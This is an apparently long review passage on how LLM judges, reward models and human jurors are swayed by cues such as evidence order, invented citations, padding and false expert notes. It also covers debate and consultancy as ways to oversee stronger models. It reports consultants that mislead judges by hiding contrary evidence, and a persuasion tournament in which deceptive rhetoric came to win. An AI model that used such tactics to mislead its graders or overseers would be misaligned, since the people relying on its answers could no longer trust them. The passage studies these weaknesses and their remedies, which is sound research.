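Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o applies precedent correctly, but it upheld about three-quarters of the convictions that the precedent gave it reason to overturn (last column). They suggest that it may be biased towards upholding decisions because appeal courts uphold most of the cases they hear. GPT-4o mentioned precedent in 99% of its explanations, compared with 61% for the judges, so its explanations make it seem more faithful to precedent than its verdicts do.

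Posner and Saran had difficulty getting GPT-4o to consider sympathy. They told it that real judges do so and that it should too, but it still treated the two defendants alike. When they told it to decide as a legal realist, it upheld the remorseful defendant's conviction every time and gave policy reasons for the existing rule. Sympathy did affect its answers when they asked it to say, as a legal scholar, whether the trial court had been correct. By their account, however, GPT-4o agreed more often with the conviction when the defendant was sympathetic, whereas the judges were more lenient toward that defendant.

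They then repeated the experiment with six newer models, running each at two randomness settings. Precedent had the expected effect in 11 of the 12 runs. Sympathy had no clear effect on Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash or o4-mini. Llama 4 Scout was more lenient towards the sympathetic defendant in both runs, and GPT-4.1 was more lenient in one. Gemini 2.5 Pro was harsher towards him in one run and unaffected in the other.

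Posner and Saran suggest that the summaries given to GPT-4o left out the subtle signs of sympathy, which newer models could find in the full documents. This explanation is doubtful because the details about the defendant's attitude appeared only in the agreed facts and the briefs, and GPT-4o received both in full. Differences between models, or chance, may explain the mixed results better.

Gemini 3 Pro seems to have followed precedent much more strictly than GPT-4o. Its rate of upholding the conviction differed from the human judges' rate by an average of 58 to 60 percentage points across the four versions of the case, and a model that followed the precedent in every run would differ by about 58. Gemini 3 Pro's greater consistency in applying the rule made it less like the federal judges than GPT-4o was.

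Ignoring sympathy and following precedent could be a strength or a weakness in a judge. A formalist would approve. Posner and Saran are more doubtful, partly because the models behaved like students, and few people think students make better judges than professionals. They argue that human judges sometimes depart from a rule because applying it would produce a bad outcome. In this experiment, 16% of the federal judges' explanations mentioned policy and none mentioned sympathy, so it is unclear whether their leniency was a considered departure from the rule or whether they were simply swayed.

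### The order of the evidence

The order of evidence can affect people as well as models. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on six simplified criminal cases from Poland, each with one passage suggesting guilt and another suggesting innocence. The human data came from an earlier experiment in which 120 people, including judges, prosecutors, defense attorneys and people without legal training, gave 715 final ratings of guilt from 1 to 10. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 gave 720 ratings each.

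People and both models gave higher ratings when the incriminating passage came last, although under Bayes' rule the order of the passages should not change the odds of guilt.

The researchers also asked for an extra rating after the first passage in half the trials. The table gives the average final ratings.

| Who decided | Extra rating? | Incriminating passage first | Incriminating passage last | Difference |
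|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | No | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| People | Yes | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o | No | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | No | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2 | Yes | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |

GPT-4o was at least as sensitive to the order as people were, but GPT-5.2 was much less sensitive. The small differences for GPT-5.2 are slightly uncertain because random assignment gave each condition a different mix of cases. Order still had a clear effect in a regression that controlled for this mix.

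Rating guilt halfway through, as well as at the end, affected people and GPT-4o differently. In people, the extra rating strengthened the influence of the last passage, so final ratings fell when that passage favored innocence and rose when it favored guilt. In GPT-4o, it raised the final rating whichever passage came last. The model may have anchored on its earlier number, but Bessis and colleagues point out that simply adding a step could have caused the increase. Asking an unrelated question halfway through instead would show whether the effect depends on rating guilt. GPT-5.2 was closer to the human pattern, although the extra rating made almost no difference when the evidence of innocence came last.

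LLM judges and humans both gave more weight to later evidence. This supports the view that LLM judges share human weaknesses, but it does not establish a shared cause. Researchers often attribute the effect in jurors to better memory for recent evidence, whereas a model has the whole case in its prompt. Bessis and colleagues suggest that models may have learned this pattern from ordinary writing, where later statements often update or conclude earlier ones.

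### Guilt ratings and guilty verdicts

Simulated jurors can also differ from people in how certain they must be to convict. *LLMs as Jurors* (Sun, Zappalà and colleagues, 2025) repeated a 2023 mock-jury experiment about a sexual assault case with GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers varied the defendant's race and social status, the number of allegations, and the delay before the assault was reported. Each model gave 768 responses.

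| | LLM jurors | Mock jurors |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the probability of guilt (0–100) | 63.6 | 58.8 |
| Guilty verdicts | 21% | 49% |

The models gave higher probabilities of guilt than people did, but convicted less than half as often. These results may be compatible. A juror who thinks a defendant is 64% likely to be guilty should normally acquit, because the criminal standard of proof requires much more certainty. The models may have applied that standard more strictly than people did.

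They may also have given less varied ratings. Suppose every juror convicts at 80 or above. If ratings follow a normal curve with an average of 64 and a standard deviation of 10, about 5% of jurors convict. With an average of 59 and a standard deviation of 30, about 24% do. A group with a lower average can therefore convict more often because its members disagree more. Comparing the verdicts of people and models that gave the same rating would help separate the two explanations.

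The difference matters for measuring sway. If most of a model's ratings are well below its threshold for conviction, a cue can raise them considerably without changing many verdicts. The same rise could change many more verdicts among people whose ratings are closer to the threshold.

People and models were both more inclined to find guilt when the defendant was White rather than Black, and when there were five allegations rather than one. Race has no bearing on guilt, so its effect is clear evidence that both groups were swayed. The extra allegations may be relevant, but most legal systems restrict such evidence because it can prejudice a jury.

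The models gave higher guilt ratings when the alleged victim had reported the assault sooner (the delays were 5, 20 or 35 years), while the delay had little effect on people's ratings. Sun and colleagues found that the models' ratings of how strong the victim's memory was partly accounted for this effect. The explanation is plausible, but it relies on the models' own answers, and a model that already considers the defendant guilty may rate the victim's memory as stronger for that reason.

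## Whether newer models, instructions or evidence-gathering reduce the sway

A remedy for sway should stop a judge from reacting to irrelevant cues without making it ignore useful evidence. Researchers who study eyewitness testimony distinguish sensitivity from skepticism. A more sensitive juror doubts weak testimony but still believes strong testimony, while a more skeptical juror doubts both. Similarly, an LLM judge that learns to reject every citation is no longer swayed by invented ones, but it also rejects real ones.

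### Judges from 2024 and 2026

Newer LLM judges react much less to the order of the answers, but not less to cues overall. The table gives Lukassen and colleagues' results as excess, the number of verdicts in 100 that a cue changes beyond chance. The figures for individual cues come from rounded rates, so they may be off by one.

| Judge | Answers swapped | Claimed majority | Famous model names | Average of all twelve tests |
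|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024 group) | 37 | 15 | 10 | 14.0 |
| GPT-4o (2024 group) | 21 | 3 | 6 | 8.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3 | 1 | 1 | 11.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 9.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 | 5 | 0 | 9.7 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 9.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6 | 6 | 1 | 8.6 |

No 2026 judge met the researchers' threshold for a bias on any of these three cues. But the improvement since GPT-4o is clear only for order, because GPT-4o already reacted little to a claimed majority.

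On average, the 2026 judges did no better than GPT-4o. Emotional tone swayed them as much as it swayed GPT-4o. They reacted less to the order of the answers, but this improvement was offset by stronger reactions to padding and invented citations. The average depends on the choice of tests, and the newer judges do badly on the two of the twelve that add padding or a citation to the better answer.

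The newer judges were also no better than GPT-4o at detecting bad reasoning. For this test, GPT-4-Turbo rewrote the better answer's reasoning as nonsense but kept the correct result. In one rewrite, the price of a magazine depends on unicorn horns and the riddle of the Sphinx. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed its verdict in 62% of cases, GPT-4o in 97%, and the 2026 judges in 89 to 97%. Some of the unchanged verdicts were not mistakes, because the judge had already chosen the other answer before the rewrite.

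These cues can still sway judges built on newer models. A claimed majority sways the typed decision models Perplexity Decider and Clef far more than Qwen3.8-27B, the model both are built on. Qwen3.8-27B writes an explanation before its verdict and the decision models do not, so explaining may help. But the decision models also had further training and received the prompt in a different form, and the study cannot separate the effects of these differences.

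The effect of answer order has a more reliable remedy, though an angry tone has none as simple. A tester can ask a typed decision model about both orders and average the two probabilities. Each answer then appears once in each place, which removes the effect of order by construction. This takes twice as many queries, and it changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 percentage points.

The closest human equivalent of a newer model is probably a more experienced judge, and experience does not reliably make people harder to sway either. The researchers who voted on SciArena marked answers down for irrelevant citations, which ordinary visitors to Search Arena rewarded. But in the war-crimes experiment, the federal judges were more lenient towards the remorseful defendant, while the law students treated both defendants alike.

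### Warnings to LLM judges and jurors

The easiest remedy to apply is a warning in the prompt. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang and colleagues told the judge, Qwen 2.5 14B, to ignore attempts at persuasion and grade only the quality of the solution. The problems came from a single collection. The warning weakened some appeals, including those to consistency and pity, but not appeals to identity or reciprocity. When the judge instead reasoned step by step before scoring, persuasive remarks tended to raise its scores even more, and their language often became part of its reasoning.

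The effects in these comparisons are too small for a test on 100 problems to show whether a warning worked. In the main experiment, an appeal to identity raised this judge's average score on the same collection by 0.7%, and an appeal to reciprocity raised it by 0.5%. Each increase is about 0.02 points on a scale of 0 to 5.

Reasoning helped somewhat in EMBER, but it did not stop Qwen3-32B from accepting almost every one-sided argument in the divided appeals.

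Lukassen and colleagues also warned every judge about order, length and names, but the 2026 LLM judges still penalized padding. GPT-3.5 Turbo reacted strongly to order despite the same warning, so a warning alone is not enough. The warning's effect is unknown because no judge was tested without it.

Court judges give jurors similar warnings, known as directions. Helm (2021), in *Evaluating witness testimony*, tested two kinds on 411 British adults, who read a short murder case that depended on two eyewitnesses. The case was loosely based on that of Sam Hallam, whose conviction an appeal court quashed in 2012. In the strong version, both witnesses identified the defendant immediately and independently. In the weak version, one identified him only after seeing him in the street the next day, and the other only after hearing his name from the first. All eight memory experts who reviewed the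 weak version would have acquitted.

Some participants read a basic direction before the evidence, similar to those judges give in England and Wales, warning that even an honest and convincing witness can be wrong. Others read a "training direction", which described experiments on false memory and explained how such memories form. A third group read neither.

The basic direction did not significantly change verdicts, though it made participants less sure that the defendant was responsible. The training direction cut guilty verdicts on the weak evidence from 41% to 24%, but barely changed them on the strong evidence (72% without it, 73% with it). The gap between the strong and weak cases grew from 31 to 50 percentage points, which suggests that participants became more sensitive to the strength of the evidence, not just more skeptical.

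This conclusion is tentative because the direction's effect did not vary significantly with the strength of the evidence (p = 0.096). Participants also decided alone, and nearly a quarter still convicted on evidence that the experts had found insufficient.

Helm explains the difference with the elaboration likelihood model. A bare warning gives jurors no reasons to assess, so they rely on the judge's authority, whereas an explanation lets them evaluate the warning themselves. *Can You Trick the Grader?* also used a bare warning. A fairer test for LLM judges would compare that warning with an explanation of when and why each cue misleads, and would include sound solutions to check that the LLM judge does not simply become harsher.

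### Retraining reward models

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to remove shortcuts from reward models by changing their training data. They took pairs of answers from the original data in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon. They had GPT-4o add the feature to the answer that annotators had rejected, so that the preferred answer in every new pair was the one without it. They then retrained the models on these pairs, along with ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena.

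This reduced the average miscalibration rate from 39.4% to 32.5% and barely changed the models' scores on a general benchmark. The effect varied by feature.

| Feature | Change in miscalibration rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| Structure | +4.7 |

The method worked best where people clearly disliked a feature and the models did not. It backfired for structure. The models already favored lists about as often as people did, so teaching them to disfavor lists made their judgments less like people's. The same happened with sycophancy, which the reward models had favored less often than people did even before retraining.

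A model can also prefer a feature as often as people do and still disagree with them about individual answers. Retraining halved the average gap between the models' skew and people's, from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, but reduced miscalibration, the rate at which the models disagreed with people on individual pairs, by only about a sixth. People chose the longer version in 33.7% of pairs. A model that chose it equally often, but independently of people's choices, would disagree with them in 2 × 0.337 × 0.663, or about 45%, of cases. To do better, it has to learn when extra length is useful, which it can't learn from pairs in which the longer answer always loses. Some disagreement would remain even then, because the human voters often disagreed with one another about length.

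Both this method and the training direction for jurors teach through examples, but the direction also explained why memories fail. The new pairs show only that the answer with a given feature is rejected, without explaining why. Adding pairs in which people preferred the longer or more structured answer might teach the models when people prefer such answers and when they don't.

### Judges that can check the work

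If LLM judges are easy to sway because they cannot check anything, giving them tools should help. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Grounded but Not Immune* with judges that assess how well AI agents do tasks such as fixing software or reorganizing files. Each judge received a full record of the agent's actions, along with tools to examine the result, for instance by running code, querying a database or searching the web. For most of the roughly 980 tasks, automatic checks had established whether the agent had succeeded.

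Each judge assessed every task three times, and its majority decision counted as its verdict. It then assessed each task three more times with a note in its instructions that contradicted this verdict. The note stated that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and was confident that it met all the requirements, or that it left some unmet. The table shows how often these notes reversed correct verdicts, and how accurate each judge would be if it saw only misleading notes.

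| Judge | Correct verdicts reversed | Accuracy without a note | Accuracy with misleading notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 38% | 76.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28% | 70.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24% | 72.1% | 54.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11% | 74.7% | 66.8% |

Claude Opus 4.7 was the most accurate judge without the note and the least accurate with it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted the note best, but it had produced the work in two of the five collections of tasks and may have favored its own work. On the other three collections, the note still reversed only 21% of Sonnet's correct verdicts, about half the rate for Opus (40%).

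The percentages may include some ordinary inconsistency, because some verdicts might have changed even without a note. Even a hesitant remark from someone who had "only skimmed" the work reversed 8% of correct verdicts. The expert's note reversed 26% across the same judges and tasks, so most of its effect is unlikely to be chance.

In one task, an agent had to add 200 customer records to a database. The judge counted the new records, checked samples and passed the work with a confidence of 0.99. When it was also given a note stating that an expert had verified that the agent failed, the judge again confirmed that all 200 records were there and called the evidence clear, but it deferred to the expert and failed the work with a confidence of 0.70.

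Brown and colleagues had a panel of three models, including Claude Opus 4.7 itself, compare such reversals with the judge's original assessment. They classified 75% of the harmful reversals by Opus and 67% of those by Sonnet as over-trust, meaning that the judge reached the right conclusion and then abandoned it. In other cases, a judge invented a requirement or stopped looking too soon. One agent had analyzed 12 made-up employees instead of a database of about 300,000. Without a note, the judge discovered this after using its tools 30 times and rated the work 25% complete. With a note claiming that the work was complete, the judge stopped after 11 uses and rated it 95% complete.

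The two Claude models reversed more correct verdicts when they investigated for longer. This does not show that investigating longer caused the reversals, because a judge may investigate longer when the note and the evidence conflict or when the task is difficult.

Deferring to an expert is sometimes reasonable. These judges were right about three-quarters of the time without a note, so the odds that a typical verdict was correct were about 3 to 1. Suppose an expert is right 90% of the time and makes mistakes independently of the judge. By Bayes' rule, the expert's disagreement divides those odds by nine, leaving 1 to 3, so the judge should change its verdict. But if a judge has good reason to be 99% sure, its odds start at 99 to 1 and are still 11 to 1 after the expert disagrees. The judge in the database example should therefore have kept its verdict if its original confidence was justified.

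The study included no human judges, but people can also be too trusting. Brown and colleagues cite research in public administration and pathology on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice.

The researchers also tried four remedies with Sonnet: a warning that earlier reviews might be unreliable, a checklist that required evidence for each requirement, guidelines drawn from the judge's past assessments, and a second review, without tools, of every decision to fail the work. Without any remedy, the note in this test reversed 18% of correct verdicts and corrected 30% of wrong ones. The last column applies these rates to a hypothetical judge that is right on 75 of 100 tasks without a note and then always sees a note that contradicts its verdict.

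| Remedy | Correct verdicts reversed | Wrong verdicts corrected | Right verdicts out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% | 69 |
| Warning | 5% | 12% | 74 |
| Evidence checklist | 16% | 19% | 68 |
| Guidelines from past assessments | 8% | 13% | 72 |
| Second review | 16% | 29% | 70 |

The one-line warning worked best and nearly restored the judge's original accuracy. But it also removed more than half of the useful corrections, so it made the judge more skeptical of correct notes as well as false ones. Where reviewers are usually right, this would do more harm than the table shows. The result is also optimistic because the researchers wrote the warning knowing that the judge would face a false review.

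Rewording the note can also reduce its influence. In a separate test, Sonnet looked for listed types of error in an agent's work. It marked 65% of the errors it had previously left unmarked when a note asserted that they were present, but only 22% when the note said that an expert had flagged them and that they still needed checking. A developer passing on an earlier review can therefore present it as something to verify.

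### Panels of models and juries

Voting among several judges helps only if most of them are right and they make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 75% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 84% of the time. But when the better answer carried an invented citation, the median LLM judge of 2026 chose that answer 31% of the time. A majority of three such judges, again independent, would choose it 23% of the time. Voting has no effect if the judges all make the same mistakes, as different models often do.

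A panel can remove random inconsistency but not a reaction that most of its members share. In the study of tool-using judges, each verdict was already the majority of three runs, and the expert's note still reversed many of them.

Another arrangement passes only uncertain verdicts to a second judge. In most of the tests by Lukassen and colleagues, cues flipped 30% of the verdicts that typed decision models had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those given with more than 0.9. A second judge would see many of the vulnerable verdicts, but it would miss many of the mistakes caused by an emotional tone or by a citation on the better answer, because those cues also overturned confident verdicts.

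Jurors also vote, but they discuss the case first. Salerno and colleagues studied 32 juries of six students each. In their mock trial, a man blamed his colon cancer on chemicals at work, and two experts presented conflicting studies on rats. Jurors gave a verdict and their confidence in it before and after deliberating for up to half an hour. The researchers combined each juror's verdict and confidence into a score from 1 (certain of the wrong verdict) to 22 (certain of the right one).

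| Cross-examination of the weaker expert | Before deliberation | After deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed flaws in the research | 16.3 | 17.5 |
| Covered only matters such as credentials and pay | 15.3 | 16.5 |

The researchers conclude that deliberation helped only when jurors had heard about the flaws, but the simple averages rose by about the same amount in both groups. The conclusion comes from a statistical model that also includes need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys thinking hard. In that model, jurors with a low need for cognition who had not heard about the flaws became less accurate after deliberating, but this result just missed statistical significance.

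There is better evidence that discussion helped jurors who knew about the flaws. Their average rating of the weaker expert's credibility fell from 4.5 to 3.5 out of 6, while the stronger expert's rose from 4.5 to 5.1. Even so, only 13 of all 32 juries unanimously reached the right verdict. The others reached the wrong one or could not agree.

About 80% of the jurors' comments on the experts were about the research, and 14% were about peripheral matters such as credentials and pay. Juries that spent a larger share of their comments on peripheral matters were somewhat more likely to reach the right verdict. The association was barely significant, and it was clearest when jurors who already favored the stronger expert made these comments after hearing about the flaws. Salerno and colleagues suggest that peripheral points helped these jurors persuade other jurors whom the scientific arguments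 had not convinced.

Models in a simple vote don't discuss their answers, so one that detects that a cited book does not exist is outvoted by two that don't. Discussion would let it pass this on to the others, but a persuasive model that is wrong could also sway them.

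## When a persuasive model argues before a weaker judge

In most of the experiments described so far, no one points out to the judge that a citation is invented or a confident claim is false. Debate adds an opponent with a reason to do so. Comparing debate with consultancy shows whether that opponent protects a judge who knows less than the models or reasons less well.

### How debate and consultancy work

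Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Several later experiments follow the procedure in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Two copies of the same model debate a question with one right and one wrong answer, and each copy defends one of the answers. Each copy first reasons in private notes that the judge never sees, then both write their opening arguments at the same time. In two further rounds, each copy reads what the other has written, attacks it and defends its own answer. The judge then reads the whole transcript and picks an answer.

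In consultancy, a single model argues for one answer over the same three rounds, and the judge can ask it questions between rounds. The experimenters assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, without telling the judge when. This resembles a bad case of ordinary human feedback, in which a person rates a model's answers but cannot detect its mistakes. Khan and colleagues allowed a consultant 300 words per argument and each debater 150, so that judges read about the same amount in consultancy and debate.

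The case for debate rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. A wrong answer usually conflicts with some evidence. Its defender has to explain away every conflict the opponent raises, while the opponent needs only one that the judge can recognize. If the claim holds, models trained to win debates should learn to tell the truth. Irving and his colleagues hoped that both debaters would be honest at every equilibrium, a state in which neither side can do better by changing its strategy. The claim therefore concerns debaters that play as well as possible, and experiments with existing models test it only indirectly.

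### A story the judge has not read

Khan and colleagues ran the first large comparison of human and LLM judges in this setting. The questions were about science-fiction stories of roughly 7,000 tokens, which only the debaters and consultants had read. GPT-4-Turbo was both the debater and the LLM judge, so having read the story was the debaters' only advantage over that judge. A tool marked a quotation as verified if it matched the story word for word, and judges were told to trust only verified quotations. Twenty-one people gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions.

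| Help for the judge | Human judges | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

Debate raised accuracy by 28 percentage points for both people and the LLM judge. Consultancy raised it by 18 points for people but only 6 for the LLM judge, so the LLM judge did worst relative to people when it heard a single adviser. The gains for people are approximate because their accuracy without help was measured on a separate set of 24 questions.

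This fits the view that LLM judges are easier to sway, but Khan and colleagues had trained 30 human annotators and kept only the 21 who agreed most with the others and explained their verdicts best. The LLM judge had no comparable preparation. When the researchers showed it a few earlier debates with the right answers marked, its accuracy rose by about 6 points.

Human judges tended to be underconfident after a debate, while the LLM judge was overconfident. People gave about two-thirds of their verdicts with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those were right. Swapping the positions of the two answers sometimes made the LLM judge reverse its verdict while remaining more than 98% confident.

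Khan and colleagues then read the transcript behind every wrong human verdict. In 74% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge had failed to get the consultant to reveal key evidence. The consultant quoted passages that favored its answer and left out those that contradicted it, and the judge could not tell whether it was hiding contrary passages or there were none. The judge accepted the consultant's answer without plausible evidence in only 14% of the mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes the same pattern in an earlier experiment, where the consultant caused many human errors by obscuring the evidence.

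Omission misled human judges more than style did, and an opponent who has read the story can quote the missing passage. When human judges chose the wrong answer in debates, it was usually because the debater with the right answer had failed to quote that passage. Poor choice of quotations contributed to 67% of these mistakes, and an inattentive judge to 25%.

Another test, run only with the LLM judge, measured the effect of the debaters' own prose. The judge was least accurate when debaters could argue but not use the quotation tool, more accurate when they could do both, and most accurate when they could only quote. A fluent explanation can support either answer, but the story contains better quotations for the right one. The LLM judge also rated debaters as more persuasive when they wrote 200 or 300 words instead of 100, so the main experiment had strict word limits.

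### Why persuasion helps in debate and harms in consultancy

Khan and colleagues made the models more persuasive without telling them which answers were right. In the most effective method, a model wrote multiple versions of each argument (16, for example), and a second model, which had not read the story, chose the one most likely to convince a judge.

They rated the debaters with Elo, the system that ranks chess players, and gave each model one rating for arguing the right answer (R) and another for arguing the wrong one (W). If two copies of a model debate each other, the ratings predict how often the right side wins, which is also the judge's accuracy:

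accuracy in debate = 1 / (1 + 10^((W − R)/400))

When the debater arguing for the correct answer is rated 200 points above its opponent, the judge is right 76% of the time. Accuracy doesn't change if both ratings rise equally, so greater persuasiveness helps only if it raises the correct side's rating more, as it did in this experiment. This may be partly because more persuasive debaters also used more and longer verified quotations.

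Consultancy follows a different formula. Let a be the share of judges that a consultant convinces when it has the right answer, and b the share that it convinces when it has the wrong one:

accuracy in consultancy = ½ + ½(a − b)

Suppose a consultant argues for the right answer half the time, and convinces 80% of judges when right and 40% when wrong. The judges' accuracy is then 70%. If better arguments raise these shares to 90% and 70%, accuracy falls to 60%. The consultant has become more persuasive in both roles, but it had more room to improve when wrong. Khan and colleagues found this pattern and suggest that it arises because developers train chatbots to be honest, so the models already argue well for right answers and poorly for wrong ones. In a debate, the judge can side with only one debater, so better arguments cannot raise both shares at once.

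The same honesty training weakens the evidence that lying is harder. Khan and colleagues noticed that models with the wrong answer often conceded. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models were most persuasive when defending positions that matched their own beliefs, and offers this as evidence that lying is harder. But both findings could reflect a trained reluctance to argue for falsehoods, which a model trained to deceive might not have.

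People and LLM judges may also find different debaters persuasive. Khan and colleagues gave human judges debates by two weaker debaters that LLM judges had rated 139 points apart. The human judges' results for the two were very similar, though they were less accurate with both than with GPT-4-Turbo's debates. The researchers conclude that different things persuade people and LLMs, but each comparison used different questions.

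In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) tested named kinds of rhetoric more directly, again with a story hidden from an LLM judge. The same model argued under instructions from seven families, including rationality, authority, emotional appeal and deception. After each tournament, the researchers dropped the less successful half of most families and had a model write variations on the rest. In the run they describe, which used a small model, rationality was rated highest for most of the 20 generations, but deception overtook it in the last two. This single example suggests that a judge who can't see the story can come to reward deception even with an opponent present. It does not show that deception made the judge less accurate, because the model used each strategy to argue for right answers as well as wrong ones.

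### When the judge can see everything

If debate works mainly by delivering evidence, it should help less when the judge already has the evidence. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using nine question sets and only LLM judges. In three sets, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. In the other six, on subjects such as mathematics, logic and images, judges and debaters saw the same material, so the debaters' only possible advantage was ability. Gemini Pro 1.5 debated, and the judges ranged from Gemma 7B, a much weaker model, to Gemini Pro 1.5 itself.

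Debate beat consultancy on every type of task, but it didn't always beat letting the judge answer alone. When a text was hidden from the judge, debate made every judge except Gemma 7B more accurate, though giving the judge the text worked better still. On text-based questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, debate helped GPT-3.5, made no clear difference to Gemini Pro 1.0, and made Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 less accurate. Much of the gain in the story experiment may therefore have come from the quotations.

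Consultancy is also easy to outperform, because the experimenters make the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues therefore looked separately at cases where the model argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. On text-based questions with nothing hidden from the judge, that answer was right 84% of the time. A lone consultant convinced judges about equally often whether its choice was right or wrong. When an opponent was present, judges rejected somewhat more of the right answers but many more of the wrong ones.

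Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often the model is wrong. If the model is right 84% of the time, debate must raise accuracy by more than five points when the model is wrong for each point it lowers accuracy when the model is right, or overall accuracy falls. An overseer may still prefer debate, because approving a wrong answer in training teaches the model to repeat it.

Kenton and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters raised the judge's accuracy only slightly on tasks where the judge could not see the source text, and hardly at all on the others. They measured persuasiveness by how often each debater won, so their results do not show which tactics worked.

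*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) varied the strength of both debaters and judges across 13 models and compared their performance with their general ratings on Chatbot Arena. The debates used 20 questions from each of four collections, and in two of the collections only the debaters saw an accompanying text. On three collections, models with higher ratings were better judges, but as debaters they were neither better nor worse at misleading judges. A possible explanation, based on the debate formula, is that a stronger model argues better for both sides, so the improvements can cancel out. The better judges may also have known more of the answers themselves.

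From these trends, Engels and colleagues estimated that oversight by debate would succeed 51.7% of the time when the debaters' general rating was 400 points above the initial judge's. This was the highest rate among the four oversight games they studied, but a judge that guesses in a debate is right half the time. The estimate also extends beyond the data, because the models' ratings spanned only 274 points. They did not measure rhetoric in the debates.

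### Judges who already hold a view

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested how well 68 Americans, half with mainstream and half with skeptical views about COVID-19, judged claims that scientists had checked. GPT-4o argued with access to reference sources. The judges saw its arguments and citations and could question it, so its advantage lay in its general knowledge and the sources. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63% to 70%, by about the same amount in both groups. Consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61% to 60%.

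Consultants persuade judges a good deal, though the average for consultancy doesn't show it. The table shows how often judges switched when the consultant argued against their first answer.

| Human judges | Consultant was right | Consultant was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 78% | 61% |
| Skeptical views | 72% | 39% |
| All | 75% | 51% |

A consultant arguing for a false claim still changed half of the correct answers. Mainstream judges seem to have been especially easy to talk out of a correct answer, though each figure for a single group rests on only 40 to 76 sessions. Debate reduced how often they went from a right answer to a wrong one, from 23% of consultancies to 9% of debates.

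This study also measured the models' tactics by having GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash label the persuasion strategies in each session, counting a strategy only if both detected it. Conflicting evidence appeared in 67% of debates and in 43 to 56% of consultancies. Appeals to critical thinking and alternative explanations were the next most common. Attempts to build rapport, encourage empathy or tell stories were rare. The consultants therefore changed half of the correct answers mostly without emotional appeals, using material that looked like evidence. The labels do not show which strategy changed a verdict, and they provide almost no evidence on whether an opponent could counter an emotional appeal.

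When LLMs judged the same claims after a debate, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B 70.7%, almost the same as people (70.1%). Giving GPT-4o a persona with a participant's background and beliefs raised its accuracy to 77.3%, or 78.5% if the debaters also knew the persona. The reason is unclear, since a persona adds no facts about the claim. The debaters were also GPT-4o, so their only advantage over the GPT-4o judge was their sources.

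GPT-4o and the human judge were similarly accurate but often reached different verdicts. Without a persona, GPT-4o agreed with the human judge on 68% of claims after debate but on only 52% after consultancy, close to chance. A lone adviser therefore seems to have swayed people and the model on different claims, as we would expect if different things sway them.

In the newer comparison by Carro and colleagues, the claims concerned ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model than those in the earlier studies, argued about them. No text was hidden, and no tool verified quotations. People's accuracy rose from 41% to 58% with debate and went from 51% to 49% with consultancy, but the debate group started lower. The percentages imply groups of about 92 and 80 people, so the nine-point difference in final accuracy could be due to chance.

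Among LLM judges with no assigned belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% with debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that just missed statistical significance. Carro and colleagues also told Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a true or false belief about each subject. Debate then made judges with true beliefs slightly more accurate (91% to 93%) and those with false beliefs less accurate (13% to 8%). The opponent's arguments seem to have strengthened whatever view the judge started with. The researchers did not vary the debaters' rhetoric, so they could only infer its influence from the verdicts.

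### A critic that is free to agree

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested a form of debate in which neither debater has to defend an assigned answer. One copy of a model solves a problem and argues for its solution, and another copy, the critic, decides whether to agree. The judge sees the problem, the solution and the arguments, and rules whether the solution is correct. The comparison condition has no critic. The tasks were programming problems and visual logic puzzles, whose solutions the researchers could check automatically.

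They scored judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on right and wrong solutions, so a judge cannot score well by approving everything. The table shows how many points, out of 100, the critic added to this score, and how often the judge did its own checking when it reached a correct verdict.

| Debater and judge | Problems each solves alone | Gain from the critic | Judge checks, no critic | Judge checks, with critic |
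|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B (code) | 74% and 65% | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash (logic) | 63% and 13% | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 (logic) | 61% and 29% | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B (code) | 68% and 59% | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
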